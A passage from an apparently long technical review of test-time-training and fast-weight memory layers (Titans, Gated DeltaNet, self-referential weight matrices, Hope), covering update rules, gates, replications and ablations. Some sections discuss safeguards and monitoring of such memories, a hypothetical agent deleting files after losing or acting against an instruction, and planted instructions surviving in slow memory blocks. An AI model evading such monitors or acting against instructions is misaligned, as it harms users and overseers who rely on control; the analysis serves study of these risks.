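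The symmetry relates two differently trained models, so it doesn't mean that a trained model would still work if its updates were reversed. Hu reversed the inner updates in two released language models that use the test-time training layers of Sun and colleagues, without changing the slow weights. Perplexity rose from 12.8 to about 2,600 in one and from 11.3 to about 1,500 in the other. The slow weights and the direction of the updates have to match, although training may be able to match them in more than one way.

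### Squared error doesn't reverse so cleanly

Test-time training layers and Titans use squared error, which LaCT and ViTTT do not. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans, and its memory does fit the attention form. The cancellation of signs is a separate matter. For the loss ½‖v − Wk‖², the updates are

descent with value v: W + ηvkᵀ − ηWkkᵀ

ascent with value −v: W + ηvkᵀ + ηWkkᵀ

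Both updates write the new content in the same way, but they treat the old content in opposite ways. If k has length 1, descent multiplies the content W already holds at that address by 1 − η, and ascent multiplies it by 1 + η. In the one-weight example with k = 1, v = 2 and η = 0.5, descent from zero gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, while ascent with the value −2 gives 1, 2.5 and 4.75. The first step is identical, but with further steps descent converges to 2 and ascent grows without bound. Reversing the sign of the key doesn't prevent this growth, because kkᵀ is the same for k and −k. A forgetting gate could limit the growth, but it would also shrink the content at every other address.

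Hu trained a fast-weight classifier to recognize eight classes from 12 labelled examples, with the inner loop either descending or ascending this loss. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the outer loop made up for most of the reversal but not all of it. The model is tiny, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on a language model with squared error.

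How much the extra term matters depends on the write rate. If η is 0.02, one write removes only 2% of the old content at its address, and the delta rule stays close to simple addition for many tokens. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that were identical except for their inner losses. When write rates started near 0.001, squared error and the dot product gave almost the same validation loss at 160 million parameters, 3.0380 and 3.0383. When the rates started near 1, squared error did much worse than the dot product, at 3.30 against 3.05. Absolute error, whose gradient shows only whether each number is too high or too low, gave a validation loss of 3.27 even with small starting rates. The outer loop can apparently get the same result from two different losses if both gradients carry enough information about what to write.

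Hu measured the extra term's contribution in the same two released models, using the text of *War and Peace*. Removing the part of the gradient that comes from the memory's current prediction, while keeping each token's gradient at its original size, raised perplexity by less than 3%. Switching off all updates multiplied perplexity by 4.2 in one model and 4.5 in the other. On this text, the models depend heavily on writing to memory and only slightly on correcting what it already holds. Hu cautions against treating these numbers as shares of the benefit, because these layers normalize the memory's prediction before comparing it with the target, so even the remaining updates depend partly on the contents of W.

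### What perplexity can hide

A novel also rarely requires a model to replace an outdated fact, which is when correction should matter most. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTT*, found that models with similar prediction error can differ greatly in memory. They trained two versions of a LaCT language model. One computed each update from the current fast weights, and the other computed every update from W₀, as though the memory had learned nothing yet. Their training losses were nearly equal, at 1.99 and 1.98, but the first retrieved a single hidden item from long texts 28% of the time and the second 38%.

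This weakens the ascent result for language, because the only evidence for that result is perplexity. *ParaTTT* (2026) notes that LaCT also has a separate attention mechanism for nearby text. That mechanism could partly make up for a worse memory.

The version that ignored its earlier writes performed better. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a memory with several layers in a single pass, although the result at first seems to support Liu and colleagues. They therefore gave each of the memory's two layers its own delta rule. Retrieval rose to 50% and the training loss fell to 1.95, so correcting errors did help once the memory could do it effectively. Li and colleagues also tested three models that use the delta rule on a text of 32,000 tokens. The inner updates cut reconstruction error by between 71% and 82%, so the inner loop does lower the loss written for it,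 at least in these models.

*DeltaTTT* is the closest thing to a reply from the designers of a tested system, since three of the four researchers behind it also designed ViTTT. It accepts that a better inner fit need not improve results, but still uses reconstruction error as a diagnostic. The designers of test-time training layers and Titans do not appear to have published a rebuttal. Yu Sun, who led the work on test-time training layers, reviewed an early version of the paper by Liu and colleagues, but this doesn't mean he agrees with it.

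### Attention whose values depend on the past

Liu and colleagues conclude that the inner loop mixes features and does not learn in the usual sense. Rewriting its updates as linear attention doesn't establish this by itself. The rewriting uses only the chain rule, so it holds for any differentiable loss and for steps in either direction, including steps that solve a problem well. The mesa-layer solves a regression exactly, and its updates also add up to linear attention, with errors in place of values and rescaled keys, so having that form doesn't rule out optimization.

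Other researchers interpret the equivalence the opposite way. *WAM-TTT* (2026), on robots that learn from videos of people, treats the inner loss as the definition of what linear attention computes. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes both linear attention and DeltaNet as ways of solving a regression problem in context.

A more useful criterion is whether each write depends on what the memory already holds. *Vision-TTT* (2026) shows that a layer with a linear memory and squared error is plain linear attention if it computes every gradient at W₀ = 0, but attention with adjusted values if it computes each gradient at the current W. In the delta rule, the adjusted value is η(vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ), which shrinks to zero as the memory becomes accurate. Suppose the same token arrives 100 times, with k = 1, v = 2, η = 0.5 and W starting at 0. The delta rule brings W to 2 and holds it there, while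 the dot-product rule brings it to 100, and further repeats would increase it.

A layer can still optimize when its values depend on history. In the delta rule, those values contain the error that the layer is correcting. The case for calling a linear memory with a dot-product loss an optimizer is much weaker, because it adds the same amount regardless of what the memory returns, and "gradient descent" here means little more than addition. LaCT is somewhere between the two, because its hidden layers make later writes depend on earlier ones, but its loss contains no error that could reach zero.

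### What this does to the three views

The literal case relies on the loss being explicit in the code. For a dot-product layer, the code doesn't determine whether the model should raise or lower that loss. The ascent-trained model can be described as performing descent with −v as its target, but then the objective is in the learned projections rather than the code. The literal case is stronger for squared error, where reversing the update changes what happens to old content.

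The memory view holds up better than the phrase "secretly linear attention" suggests. Linear attention is itself the simplest fast-weight memory, and Hu's models failed badly when they could not write to memory. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), which builds on LaCT, still calls the fast weights a memory and describes the inner and outer loops as optimizing different quantities. But a lower inner loss need not mean a more useful memory, so the memory view no longer provides an easy way to judge one.

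A cap on W, a log of writes and a reset still work as safeguards, because none of them depends on what the inner loss means. Using the inner loss to monitor a model is riskier. An alarm triggered by any rise in that loss would go off constantly in the ascent-trained models, which work as well as the originals, and would not go off when extra inner steps made a normal model worse.

TTT-E2E may be a better candidate for such a gauge. It has no value projection whose sign the outer loop could reverse, and gradient ascent on one passage is unlikely to help with the next. Nobody seems to have tried replacing descent with ascent in TTT-E2E.

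## What the learned gates decide to remember

The inner loss determines what each update would write, but in some designs other learned parts determine how much of it reaches the memory and how long it stays there. The best-known example is *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a long-term memory design from Google Research. It is based on the observation that people remember events that violate their expectations, and it measures a token's surprise by the gradient of the inner loss. If the memory already returns the right value for the token's key, the gradient is close to zero and there is little to write. Three gates then control what happens to the gradient.

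### One update, step by step

The memory is a small neural network with fast weights W, and W(k) is its output for the key k. The inner loss is ℓ = ‖W(k) − v‖². For each token, the memory changes in two steps:

Sₜ = βₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Wₜ = (1 − αₜ)Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is a running total of recent surprise. The momentum gate β sets how much of it carries over from the previous token, the write rate η sets how much the current token adds, and α is the share of the old memory that fades. Ordinary training has the same three quantities, called momentum, learning rate and weight decay, and an engineer usually chooses them in advance. In Titans, slow weights compute new values for every token, and the outer loop trains those slow weights on next-token error. Only the memory updates run in use, as Chang explains in *Continual Learning and Memory (1)*, so the same token representation always produces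 the same gates. (Some later designs also update the gates in use.)

Suppose W is a single number, W and S both start at 0, and every token has k = 1 and v = 1. The gradient is then 2(W − 1).

| Token | η | β | α | Gradient | S | W afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | any | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second token adds only 0.25 itself. Momentum carries over the other 0.25, which is half of the first token's write. At the third token, both η and β are zero, so nothing is written and half of the memory fades.

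The third token's value doesn't affect the result. If v had been −9, the loss would have been 100 and the gradient 20, but W would still have ended at 0.5. A highly surprising token can therefore erase half of what came before without adding any of its own content. In their post on Titans, Behrouz and colleagues say that a surprise such as a picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report must be prioritized for storage. The equations don't guarantee this, because η can be zero.

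Momentum can also change the memory when nothing is surprising. If the third token had arrived with β = 0.5 and α = 0, W would have risen from its correct value to 1.25.

Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because the gradient can become very small soon after a big surprise, so that the memory misses important information that follows. Momentum may not solve this problem. When the memory is a single matrix, the momentum term S consists of earlier errors multiplied by earlier keys, so carrying it forward only repeats the earlier token's write. The later token's content can enter only through its own gradient or through the short convolution in Titans, which mixes neighboring tokens into each key and value. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up to Titans, addresses the problem more directly by measuring surprise over a window of tokens.

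### What a gate can respond to

The Titans paper says that the gates are functions of the token but gives no formula for them. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, gives one in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) for a closely related layer, Gated DeltaNet. This layer uses the delta rule with a forgetting gate. Its memory is a matrix and it has no momentum:

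W′ = (1 − α)W, then W ← W′ + η (v − W′k)kᵀ

The gates are

η = σ(w_η · x)

1 − α = exp(−eᴬ softplus(w_α · x + b))

Here x is the token's representation at that layer, σ again gives a number between 0 and 1, and softplus is a smooth function whose output is always positive. The slow weights are w_η, w_α, A and b. If A = 0, the second formula simplifies to 1/(1 + eᶻ), where z = w_α · x + b. A token with z = −4.6 leaves about 99% of the memory in place, one with z = 0 leaves half, and one with z = 4.6 leaves about 1%.

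Neither formula contains W or the error v − W′k, so the gate can't directly respond to how surprising a token is given what the memory holds. It responds to features of x, which in higher layers include whatever the lower layers have gathered from the context. The size of a write depends on both the gate and the error, and only the error measures surprise. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the Qwen3.5 models, which compute the gates from separate projections of the input.

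Behrouz and colleagues show that Titans with a matrix memory and no momentum reduces to Gated DeltaNet, which *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced. The match is slightly inexact because Titans computes the error before forgetting, while Gated DeltaNet computes it afterwards.

With a single α, everything in the matrix fades at the same rate. Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement by Moonshot AI, uses a separate rate for each dimension of the key (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Suppose a memory stores a user's instructions under the key (1, 0) and the details of a story under (0, 1). When the story ends, Kimi Delta Attention can keep 99% of the instructions and 10% of the story, while Gated DeltaNet has to keep the same percentage of both.

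The write rate has a similar limitation. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) points out that η controls both how much old content the layer erases at a key and how much new content it inserts, and that the two "need not agree". For example, if a speaker withdraws a claim without replacing it, the layer should erase the claim without writing a new one. The paper gives each operation its own gate.

### What the Titans experiments measured

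Behrouz and colleagues trained models with between 170 million and 760 million parameters. At the largest size, the memory without attention had a perplexity of 20.04 on Wikipedia text, compared with 21.18 for Gated DeltaNet, 24.17 for test-time training layers and 25.21 for a Transformer. The best of the three versions of Titans with attention did better still, at 18.61. But at 400 million parameters, the version that feeds the memory's output to attention as extra context had a perplexity of 25.61, worse than the 24.19 of a model that combined Gated DeltaNet with attention.

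The retrieval results are more striking. The researchers hid one piece of information in a long distractor text and asked the model to find it. On the hardest of three variants, with 16,000 tokens, the memory alone found it 80.6% of the time and the extra-context version of Titans 95.2%. Test-time training layers, DeltaNet, and Mamba 2 (a recurrent model with a forgetting gate) all scored zero. But the comparison left out Gated DeltaNet, which has both error correction and forgetting, so it is hard to tell how much momentum and the deeper memory contributed.

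The researchers also removed components one at a time:

| Memory | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 47.83% | 92.68% |
| Without momentum | 28.98 | 45.49% | 87.12% |
| Without forgetting | 29.04 | 45.11% | 85.60% |
| A matrix instead of a deeper network | 28.49 | 46.97% | 85.34% |
| Without the short convolution | 28.73 | 45.82% | 90.28% |

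Every component helped, and Behrouz and colleagues rank forgetting as the most helpful, followed by momentum. But those two had almost equal effects on perplexity, and depth mattered as much as forgetting on long contexts. In a separate test of memories with one to four layers, each extra layer lowered perplexity at every sequence length but slowed training.

However, these ablations don't test selectivity. Removing forgetting shows that some forgetting is useful, but a constant α might have provided most of the benefit. Measuring what the learned gates contribute would require comparing them with gates that are the same for every token.

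### Replications

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt Titans from the original paper's description, which left several details unclear, because there was no official code. Their results were mixed. When filling in hidden words in news articles, removing the memory lowered accuracy from 5.51% to 5.23%, but an ordinary baseline scored 5.58%. On film recommendations, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, close to the baseline's 0.45. The memory alone beat two baselines at forecasting electrical transformer temperatures, with an error of 0.487, although the original paper reported 0.420 on the same dataset.

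Di Nepi and colleagues then froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory on news text. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training it slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen projections no longer matched the changing memory. Letting the memory keep updating may therefore not be enough to turn Titans into a continual learner. The result is weaker evidence about Titans as designed, which learns within one long context, because the replication used small models and sequences of at most 512 tokens.

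*On Memory* (2025) compared memory mechanisms in world models, which predict how an environment will change. Titans became competitive only at the longest prediction horizon, and only on measures of the model's internal representations. Another mechanism reconstructed images best at every horizon. Together, the replications support the claim that Titans' memory helps, but not the size of the advantage reported in the original paper.

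### Gated memories in released models

Gated delta-rule layers already run in some of the largest models with public weights. Qwen3-Next combined Gated DeltaNet with full attention in September 2025 (vLLM, 2025), and Marie (2026) reports in *Qwen3.5* that the next generation scaled this design to 397 billion parameters. Qwen models kept the combination through Qwen3.8 (LMSYS, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026). The Qwen Team's report confirms this for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and uses Gated DeltaNet for three of every four token-mixing layers.

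Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi's launch post describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on Kimi Delta Attention, and Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up version of the company's earlier Kimi Linear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also uses Kimi Delta Attention. In tests with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with this layer reduced the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points, which suggests that finer control over forgetting is useful.

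Qwen3.5 depends heavily on its Gated DeltaNet layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing them multiplied perplexity by more than 35,000, compared with about 82 for removing the attention layers. But they make up three quarters of the model's token-mixing layers, and removing that many from a trained model would be destructive in any case, so the result doesn't measure how well the gates select. The Qwen Team compared 25-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. The Gated DeltaNet combination averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks and full attention 49.9%, but the team cautions that this doesn't isolate which component was responsible.

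### Useful for prediction, useful to the user

The outer loop rewards a gate for keeping whatever lowered prediction error on the training texts, which may differ from what a user or developer wants it to keep.

Suppose a user begins a long email thread with an instruction never to name a certain client. Remembering the instruction lowers the prediction loss by 3 at each of two later words, for a total of 6. Remembering that the user prefers British spelling lowers the loss by only 0.1 per word, but at 100 words, for a total of 10. If the memory has room for only one of these, training on such texts favors remembering the spelling preference. Naming the client would be far worse for the user than an American spelling, but next-token loss doesn't measure that difference.

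Forgetting also compounds from token to token. To keep half of a stored instruction for 10,000 tokens, α would have to average less than 0.00007. A rule stated only once is especially likely to be lost because later text doesn't write it again. For that reason, the fast store in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) keeps separate examples that later learning can't overwrite, instead of using this kind of memory.

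Another risk is that the gate erases instructions when the topic changes. Behrouz and colleagues mention that α near 1 can clear the entire memory. Clearing it makes sense when one article ends and an unrelated one begins, but an instruction at the start of a conversation usually applies to every topic that follows.

Corrections pose a different problem because they require replacing something already stored in memory. Suppose that in the training texts, a second date for the same meeting was a genuine correction one time in five, and otherwise a mistake. The write rate that minimizes expected squared error is then 0.2, which moves the memory a fifth of the way to the new date. After one correction, the memory would still be weighted 80% toward the old date, and the user would have to repeat the correction three more times before the new date outweighed it. Each correction is surprising,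 but the surprise doesn't raise the write rate η.

Real gates can do better than this because they respond to the token's representation. A phrase such as "sorry, I meant" may mark a correction clearly enough for the outer loop to learn a high write rate. Remembering many rules also improves prediction. A contract may define a term once and use it 50 pages later, and a model that forgot the definition would predict those pages badly. A single statement can also survive in memory, since Titans retrieved hidden items from texts of 16,000 tokens. But the prompts in those tests requested the item directly, whereas an instruction has to influence answers to questions that don't mention it.

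What the gates learn to keep also depends on the length of the training texts. The main Titans models were trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens, so the outer loop never evaluated what remained in memory after 100,000 tokens. On texts that long, the gates apply what they learned from much shorter ones.

There seems to be little published analysis of what trained Titans gates respond to. The nearest evidence comes from SR-TTT, a different design that adds a separate store to a test-time training model and saves tokens whose reconstruction loss is in roughly the top 5%. In *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, Swamynathan (2026) retracted the large retrieval gains he had originally reported, because the evaluation had let the model copy an answer it could already see. In the corrected experiments, what the store saved depended strongly on position. It held at most 1% of a hidden item placed a tenth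 of the way into the text, compared with 49% to 66% of an item in the middle of the longer texts. Early in a text, the memory has learned nothing, so every token has a high loss and none stands out.

Swamynathan thinks the bias could plausibly extend to Titans, which would be bad for instructions, since they usually come first. The inference is uncertain because Titans has no threshold, and a large early gradient there produces a large write unless the gate suppresses it. The experiment also used a single training run of a model with 15.8 million parameters. It does seem relevant that the model never reproduced the item in full in 450 trials, even when Swamynathan forced it into the store. Keeping information therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can use it.

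Attention reduces these risks in the released models. In a model that combines Gated DeltaNet with full attention, every fourth layer can still look up the original instruction while it remains in the context window. Late in the training of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, its developers weakened this backup by replacing full attention with a version that reads only selected blocks of text. Developers can also change what the gates learn by training on conversations where a good answer depends on early instructions, or by supervising the later use of stored content, as *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* does.

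### Selective retention without a goal

A gate that drops a user's instruction may look as if it has priorities of its own. In one sense it does have them. In MesaNet, the fast weights minimize a sum of squared errors in which each token i has the weight

ηᵢ (1 − αᵢ₊₁)(1 − αᵢ₊₂) … (1 − αₜ)

together with a penalty on large weights. A token with η = 0 doesn't count at all, and one later token with α = 0.5 halves the weight of everything before it. The gates are therefore a learned part of the inner objective, which supports the literal view.

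But the objective still concerns only what the memory returns, and computing a gate involves no planning. A system with the goal of remembering instructions would try another method if its usual one failed, perhaps by asking the user to repeat them. A gate that has learned to write strongly after "you must" doesn't try another method when a user phrases the instruction differently.

An agent can do the same harm whether it has forgotten an instruction or is acting against it. If its memory has lost the instruction "don't delete the originals", it may delete them without having any goal that favors deletion. Repeating the instruction before each task, or keeping it in a fixed prompt that attention always reads, should largely fix forgetting, but it would not help much if the agent still had the instruction and was acting against it. Testers could therefore restate the rule and see whether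 the behavior changes. They could also check whether the memory loses harmless rules, such as a preferred date format, as quickly as rules that restrict what the agent may do. A difference would not necessarily mean that the agent has a goal, because the training texts may have made one kind of rule more useful for prediction than the other.

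## Networks that rewrite their own update rules

Titans updates its memory while the model is in use, but the update rule stays fixed. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber described an alternative, the self-referential weight matrix, which computes its own changes.

*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) gives one reason to use a weight matrix that programs itself. When a slow network programs a fast one, it is unclear how the slow network should keep learning after training. A third network could program the slow one, but then the third would need a programmer too. A matrix that programs itself removes the need for these extra networks.

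### One matrix that programs itself

Irie, Schlag, Csordás and Schmidhuber introduced the modern version in 2022. It takes the place of the attention layer in a Transformer and processes each input x in three steps:

1. The layer multiplies W by x. The result contains the layer's output y, a key k, a query q, and a number s that sets the write rate, η = σ(s).
2. It reads W at two addresses. Wφ(q) is the target v, and Wφ(k) is what W currently holds at the key. Here φ is the softmax, which turns any vector into positive numbers that add up to 1.
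3. It writes the difference between them:

W ← W + η (v − Wφ(k)) φ(k)ᵀ

This is the delta rule, except that W now supplies the key, the target and the write rate. Each update also changes the rows of W that compute k, q and s, so it can change how the layer makes later updates. The outer loop trains only the starting matrix, W₀. In practice, the layer uses four write rates, one for each of the four parts of W.

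Unusually, the target comes from W itself rather than from a label or the next word. Each update moves the content at address φ(k) towards the content at address φ(q). Suppose one row of W is (6, 2), φ(q) is (1, 0) and φ(k) is (0, 1). The target for that row is 6 and the current content is 2, so with η = 0.5 the row becomes (6, 4). The input affects the write only by determining which columns the layer mixes and how strongly.

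Substituting Wφ(q) for v gives

W ← W (I + η (φ(q) − φ(k)) φ(k)ᵀ)

Every update multiplies W on the right by some matrix, so after any number of updates W equals W₀G, where G is the product of those matrices. The changed layer therefore responds to x exactly as the original layer would have responded to Gx. (With four write rates, each part of W has its own G.) This limits self-modification because the layer keeps the map from inputs to keys and write rates that it learned in training, and updates only transform the input before that map is applied. The limit is less severe than it may sound, since G can depend on the layer's history in complicated ways.

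### Training a rule not to forget

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber used these layers to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill when it learns a new one. Engineers usually try to prevent this with hand-designed methods, such as penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Irie and colleagues instead penalized forgetting in the outer loss and used training to find a suitable update rule.

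Each training sequence contained labelled images from task A, followed by labelled images from task B. A task had five classes with 15 examples of each, so the model saw 75 images per task. Let W_A be the fast weights after task A and W_AB the fast weights after both tasks, and let a and b be the correct answers for new test images from the two tasks. The outer loss is

−log p(a | W_A) − log p(b | W_AB) − log p(a | W_AB)

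The first two terms reward learning each task when it arrives. The third penalizes forgetting by testing task A again after task B. The labels enter the layer as part of the input x, and no inner loss compares the model's answers with them. The outer loop therefore has to find a W₀ whose self-generated updates use the labels.

Without the third term, accuracy on the first task fell to about 20%, or chance level, after the model learned the second. With the term, the model largely kept its accuracy on the first task. In one pairing, accuracy on handwritten digits improved after the model learned to classify photographs of objects.

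In the training curves of models without the third term, loss on earlier tasks rose as the models became better at learning new ones. In one run, the model first became able to learn tasks from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, without interference. At around step 2,800 it also became able to learn tasks from Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs, and then began to forget the Omniglot tasks. Irie and colleagues suggest that rules that ignore earlier learning are easier for gradient descent to find. The layer could rewrite itself with or without the third term in the outer loss, but it preserved what it had learned only when that term was included.

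They then tested the method on Split-MNIST, which presents the ten handwritten digits as five tasks of two digits each. In the easier version, the model only has to identify which of the two digits in a pair an image shows. After further meta-training on sequences of five Omniglot tasks, the self-referential model reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for the next best method. In the harder version, where the model chooses among all ten digits, it reached 84.3%, compared with 79.0% for GeMCL, another meta-learning method, and 19.5% for ordinary gradient descent. None of these methods could store old examples and retrain on them. The self-referential model had not trained on MNIST digits before the test, so the rule carried over to new data, although Omniglot characters are fairly similar to digits.

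The approach carried over much less well to harder images. Irie and colleagues placed self-referential layers on top of a frozen, pretrained vision model and tested it on two benchmarks simplified to two classes per task, where accuracy was 68.3% and 61.5%. Methods that learn prompts for a pretrained model score between 81% and 89% on the harder original versions. Some of the tasks were hard for the self-referential model even in isolation, so forgetting was only part of the problem.

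The method is also limited because the layers that process the images do not modify themselves, and learning many classes would require very long training sequences. Irie and colleagues also found the learned rule very hard to interpret. Their small model had two self-referential layers with 16 heads each and four parts per head, so fully describing how it learns would require tracking 128 changing matrices.

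### How Hope divides the work

The 1993 idea returns in Hope, the design from the nested-learning paper, but with separate memories in place of the single matrix. One memory stores content and the others produce the quantities that control the updates. For a token x,

k = W_key(x), v = W_value(x), η = W_rate(x), 1 − α = W_keep(x)

The layer outputs W_main(q), where q is the query. Here α is still the share of a memory forgotten in an update. Behrouz and colleagues use α for the share that survives, so their α appears here as 1 − α.

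They build the design in two stages. In the first, every memory changes in use and all of them learn from the same target v. Behrouz and colleagues say that such a model adapts fully to its context but still lacks self-modification. In the second stage, each memory transforms v into a target of its own, using its current weights:

v̂ᵢ = Wᵢ(v), where i stands for main, key, value, rate or keep

The same rule then updates all of the memories:

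Wᵢ ← Wᵢ ((1 − α)I − ηkkᵀ) − η ∇ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ measures the squared error between Wᵢ(k) and v̂ᵢ

The memories in Hope are small two-layer networks, but the rule is easiest to follow when a memory is a matrix W with target v̂. The gradient is then (Wk − v̂)kᵀ, and the update becomes

W ← (1 − α)W − 2ηWkkᵀ + ηv̂kᵀ

The rule subtracts the old content at k twice, once through the gradient and once through the factor in front. Behrouz and colleagues call this optimizer delta gradient descent. They add the second subtraction because neighboring tokens are closely related, so an update should account for what the memory already holds. The second subtraction also changes where the memory settles. With k of length 1, a constant v̂ and no fading, repeated small updates bring Wk to v̂/2. The inner loss is lowest at Wk = v̂, so the rule doesn't minimize it even in this simple case. The outer loop can compensate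 by making the values larger.

Much of the learning procedure remains fixed while the model is in use. Engineers chose the squared error, the optimizer, the structure of the memories and the update schedule, which divides a text into chunks. The memories produce the keys, values, targets and rates for a whole chunk from their state at its start, so the rule can change only between chunks. The model can therefore process the tokens of a chunk in parallel, which the 1993 design and its 2022 successor cannot do.

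The query projection is probably fixed too, though the paper is inconsistent. Behrouz and colleagues call it the only projection that doesn't adapt, but their update equation also includes a memory for queries, and one of their experiments compares a fixed query projection with the full model.

### When the target moves with the memory

A self-generated target can make learning unstable, because each update changes the target of the next one. Suppose the memory W and the value projection are both single numbers, with k = 1, η = 0.5 and α = 0. If W starts at 1 and v at 4, the target is v̂ = Wv = 4, and the update brings W to 2. W would stay at 2 if the target stayed at 4. But the same update also doubles the value projection, so the next time this token arrives, v is 8 and the target is 16. That brings W to 8, and one more update brings it to 128.

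Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, met this problem when they adapted Hope's self-modifying layer to images. Their models update five memories (three matrices and two single rows) as they scan an image. Without a limit on the write rate, training broke down early because the numbers in the network grew out of range.

Their remedy limits the write rate in two ways. Let c = α/‖k − v‖, leaving out some small constants. The first limit replaces η with

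c (1 − e^(−η/c))

This is close to η when η is small and never exceeds c. The second limit keeps η below 2(1 − α)/‖k‖². In the example above, nothing faded, so c would be zero and the memory could not write. With α = 0.1, c is about 0.033, and the first update multiplies W by about 0.97 instead of doubling it.

Peng and colleagues prove that, under both limits, no memory can become larger than it was at the start of the image. A memory can therefore never be further from its starting state than twice that state's size. People who argue that unbounded updates are unsafe want a built-in bound of this kind, but this one is loose, because erasing the memory completely would not break it. Another drawback is that a memory that forgets little can rewrite itself only slowly, since c is proportional to α.

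In their tests, removing the first limit made training diverge, but removing the second left accuracy unchanged at 82.3% on ImageNet. A hard cutoff at c also kept training stable but lowered accuracy to 81.8%. Hope's published equations include no such limit, yet Behrouz and colleagues trained a version with 1.3 billion parameters, so the instability may depend on the data or on the form of the memories.

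The proof also shows that the five memories cannot change independently. Within a chunk, the updates multiply all five by the same matrix. Chaining the chunks therefore gives Wᵢ = Wᵢ,₀G for every memory i, with the same G. As in the self-referential matrix, the system applies its original maps to a transformed input, but here the maps for content, keys, values, write rates and retention all share one transformation. The two-layer memories of the original Hope do not have this constraint.

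### How much self-modification contributes

*VisionHOPE* is a partial replication of Hope by a different group, on different data and with simpler memories. It also measures the contribution of self-modification fairly directly, and found a small benefit on images. When Peng and colleagues fixed the projections for keys, values, write rates and retention, and let only the content memory change, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.7%. Fixing only the keys and values gave 81.9%, and fixing only the write rates and retention gave 82.0%. The best comparable model with test-time training reached 81.8%.

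Behrouz and colleagues report larger effects on language:

| Version of Hope | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.24 | 58.1% |
| Fixed key projection | 13.77 | 56.9% |
| Fixed value projection | 13.90 | 55.1% |
| Fixed query projection | 12.19 | 57.4% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 13.41 | 56.5% |
| Without the continuum memory | 13.04 | 57.3% |

These numbers probably exaggerate the importance of the individual parts. The complete model's perplexity is the average of its two scores at 1.3 billion parameters, and the same average for Titans is about 13.5. Titans fixes all of its projections and has no continuum memory, yet it does better than a version of Hope that fixes only the value projection. The parts of Hope may depend on one another, or the reduced versions may have been less well tuned. Comparing Titans with Hope minus its continuum memory gives a better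 estimate, because it isolates the self-modifying layer as far as these results allow. Perplexity is about 0.5 lower with that layer, and adding the continuum memory lowers it by another 0.8.

The strongest case for self-modification comes from tasks that require a model to track a changing state. One is parity, where the model must determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, so its answer has to flip at every 1. Hope and the self-referential weight matrix both scored 100% on the two parity tests. A Transformer scored 46.4% and 0%, and DeltaNet scored 98.2% and 10.1%. An LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, also scored 100% on both, so a network can solve these tests without rewriting its own update rule. Hope's advantage over the LSTM is parallel training.

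### Memory blocks at different speeds

The other half of Hope is the continuum memory system, a set of feedforward blocks that update at different intervals. They replace the fixed feedforward layers of an ordinary Transformer, which store much of what the model learned in pretraining. Each block adds up its gradients over a set number of tokens and then updates its weights. For example, blocks that update every 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens would change 100 times, ten times and once, respectively, over 1,000 tokens.

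These blocks learn from gradients of the task loss, which in a language model is next-token error, as in TTT-E2E, rather than from targets they write themselves. Behrouz and colleagues describe the two halves of Hope as complementary. The self-modifying layer has a complex learning rule and a small capacity, while the continuum memory has a simple rule and a large capacity. The self-modifying layer also starts each context from states that the outer loop trained, so the changes it makes to its own rule are short-lived. The continuum memory, which is intended to last, learns in a conventional way.

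How long a block's changes last depends on how the designer connects the blocks, and Behrouz and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- In the nested variant, each block learns a starting state for the next faster one. A block returns to that state when its context ends. In the example, the fastest block would restart every 100 tokens, after ten updates.
- In the sequential variant, the output of one block is the input of the next, and the slowest level of training sets all the starting states.
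- In the independent variant, the blocks work side by side and the model combines their outputs, for example in a learned weighted sum.

Only the nested variant has a specified reset. In the other two, a block presumably keeps its changes until someone restores it. To tell whether a model carries anything over between users, an operator would therefore need to know which variant it uses and how fast its blocks update.

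Behrouz and colleagues argue that updating blocks at several speeds protects against forgetting. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it, and the knowledge can return through the fast block's starting state. A mistake or a planted instruction could return the same way, so clearing the fast blocks would not be enough to remove it. Behrouz and colleagues also say that their design reduces catastrophic forgetting in the tasks they tried but does not solve it, because any memory of limited size has to discard something.

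### What the Llama experiments test

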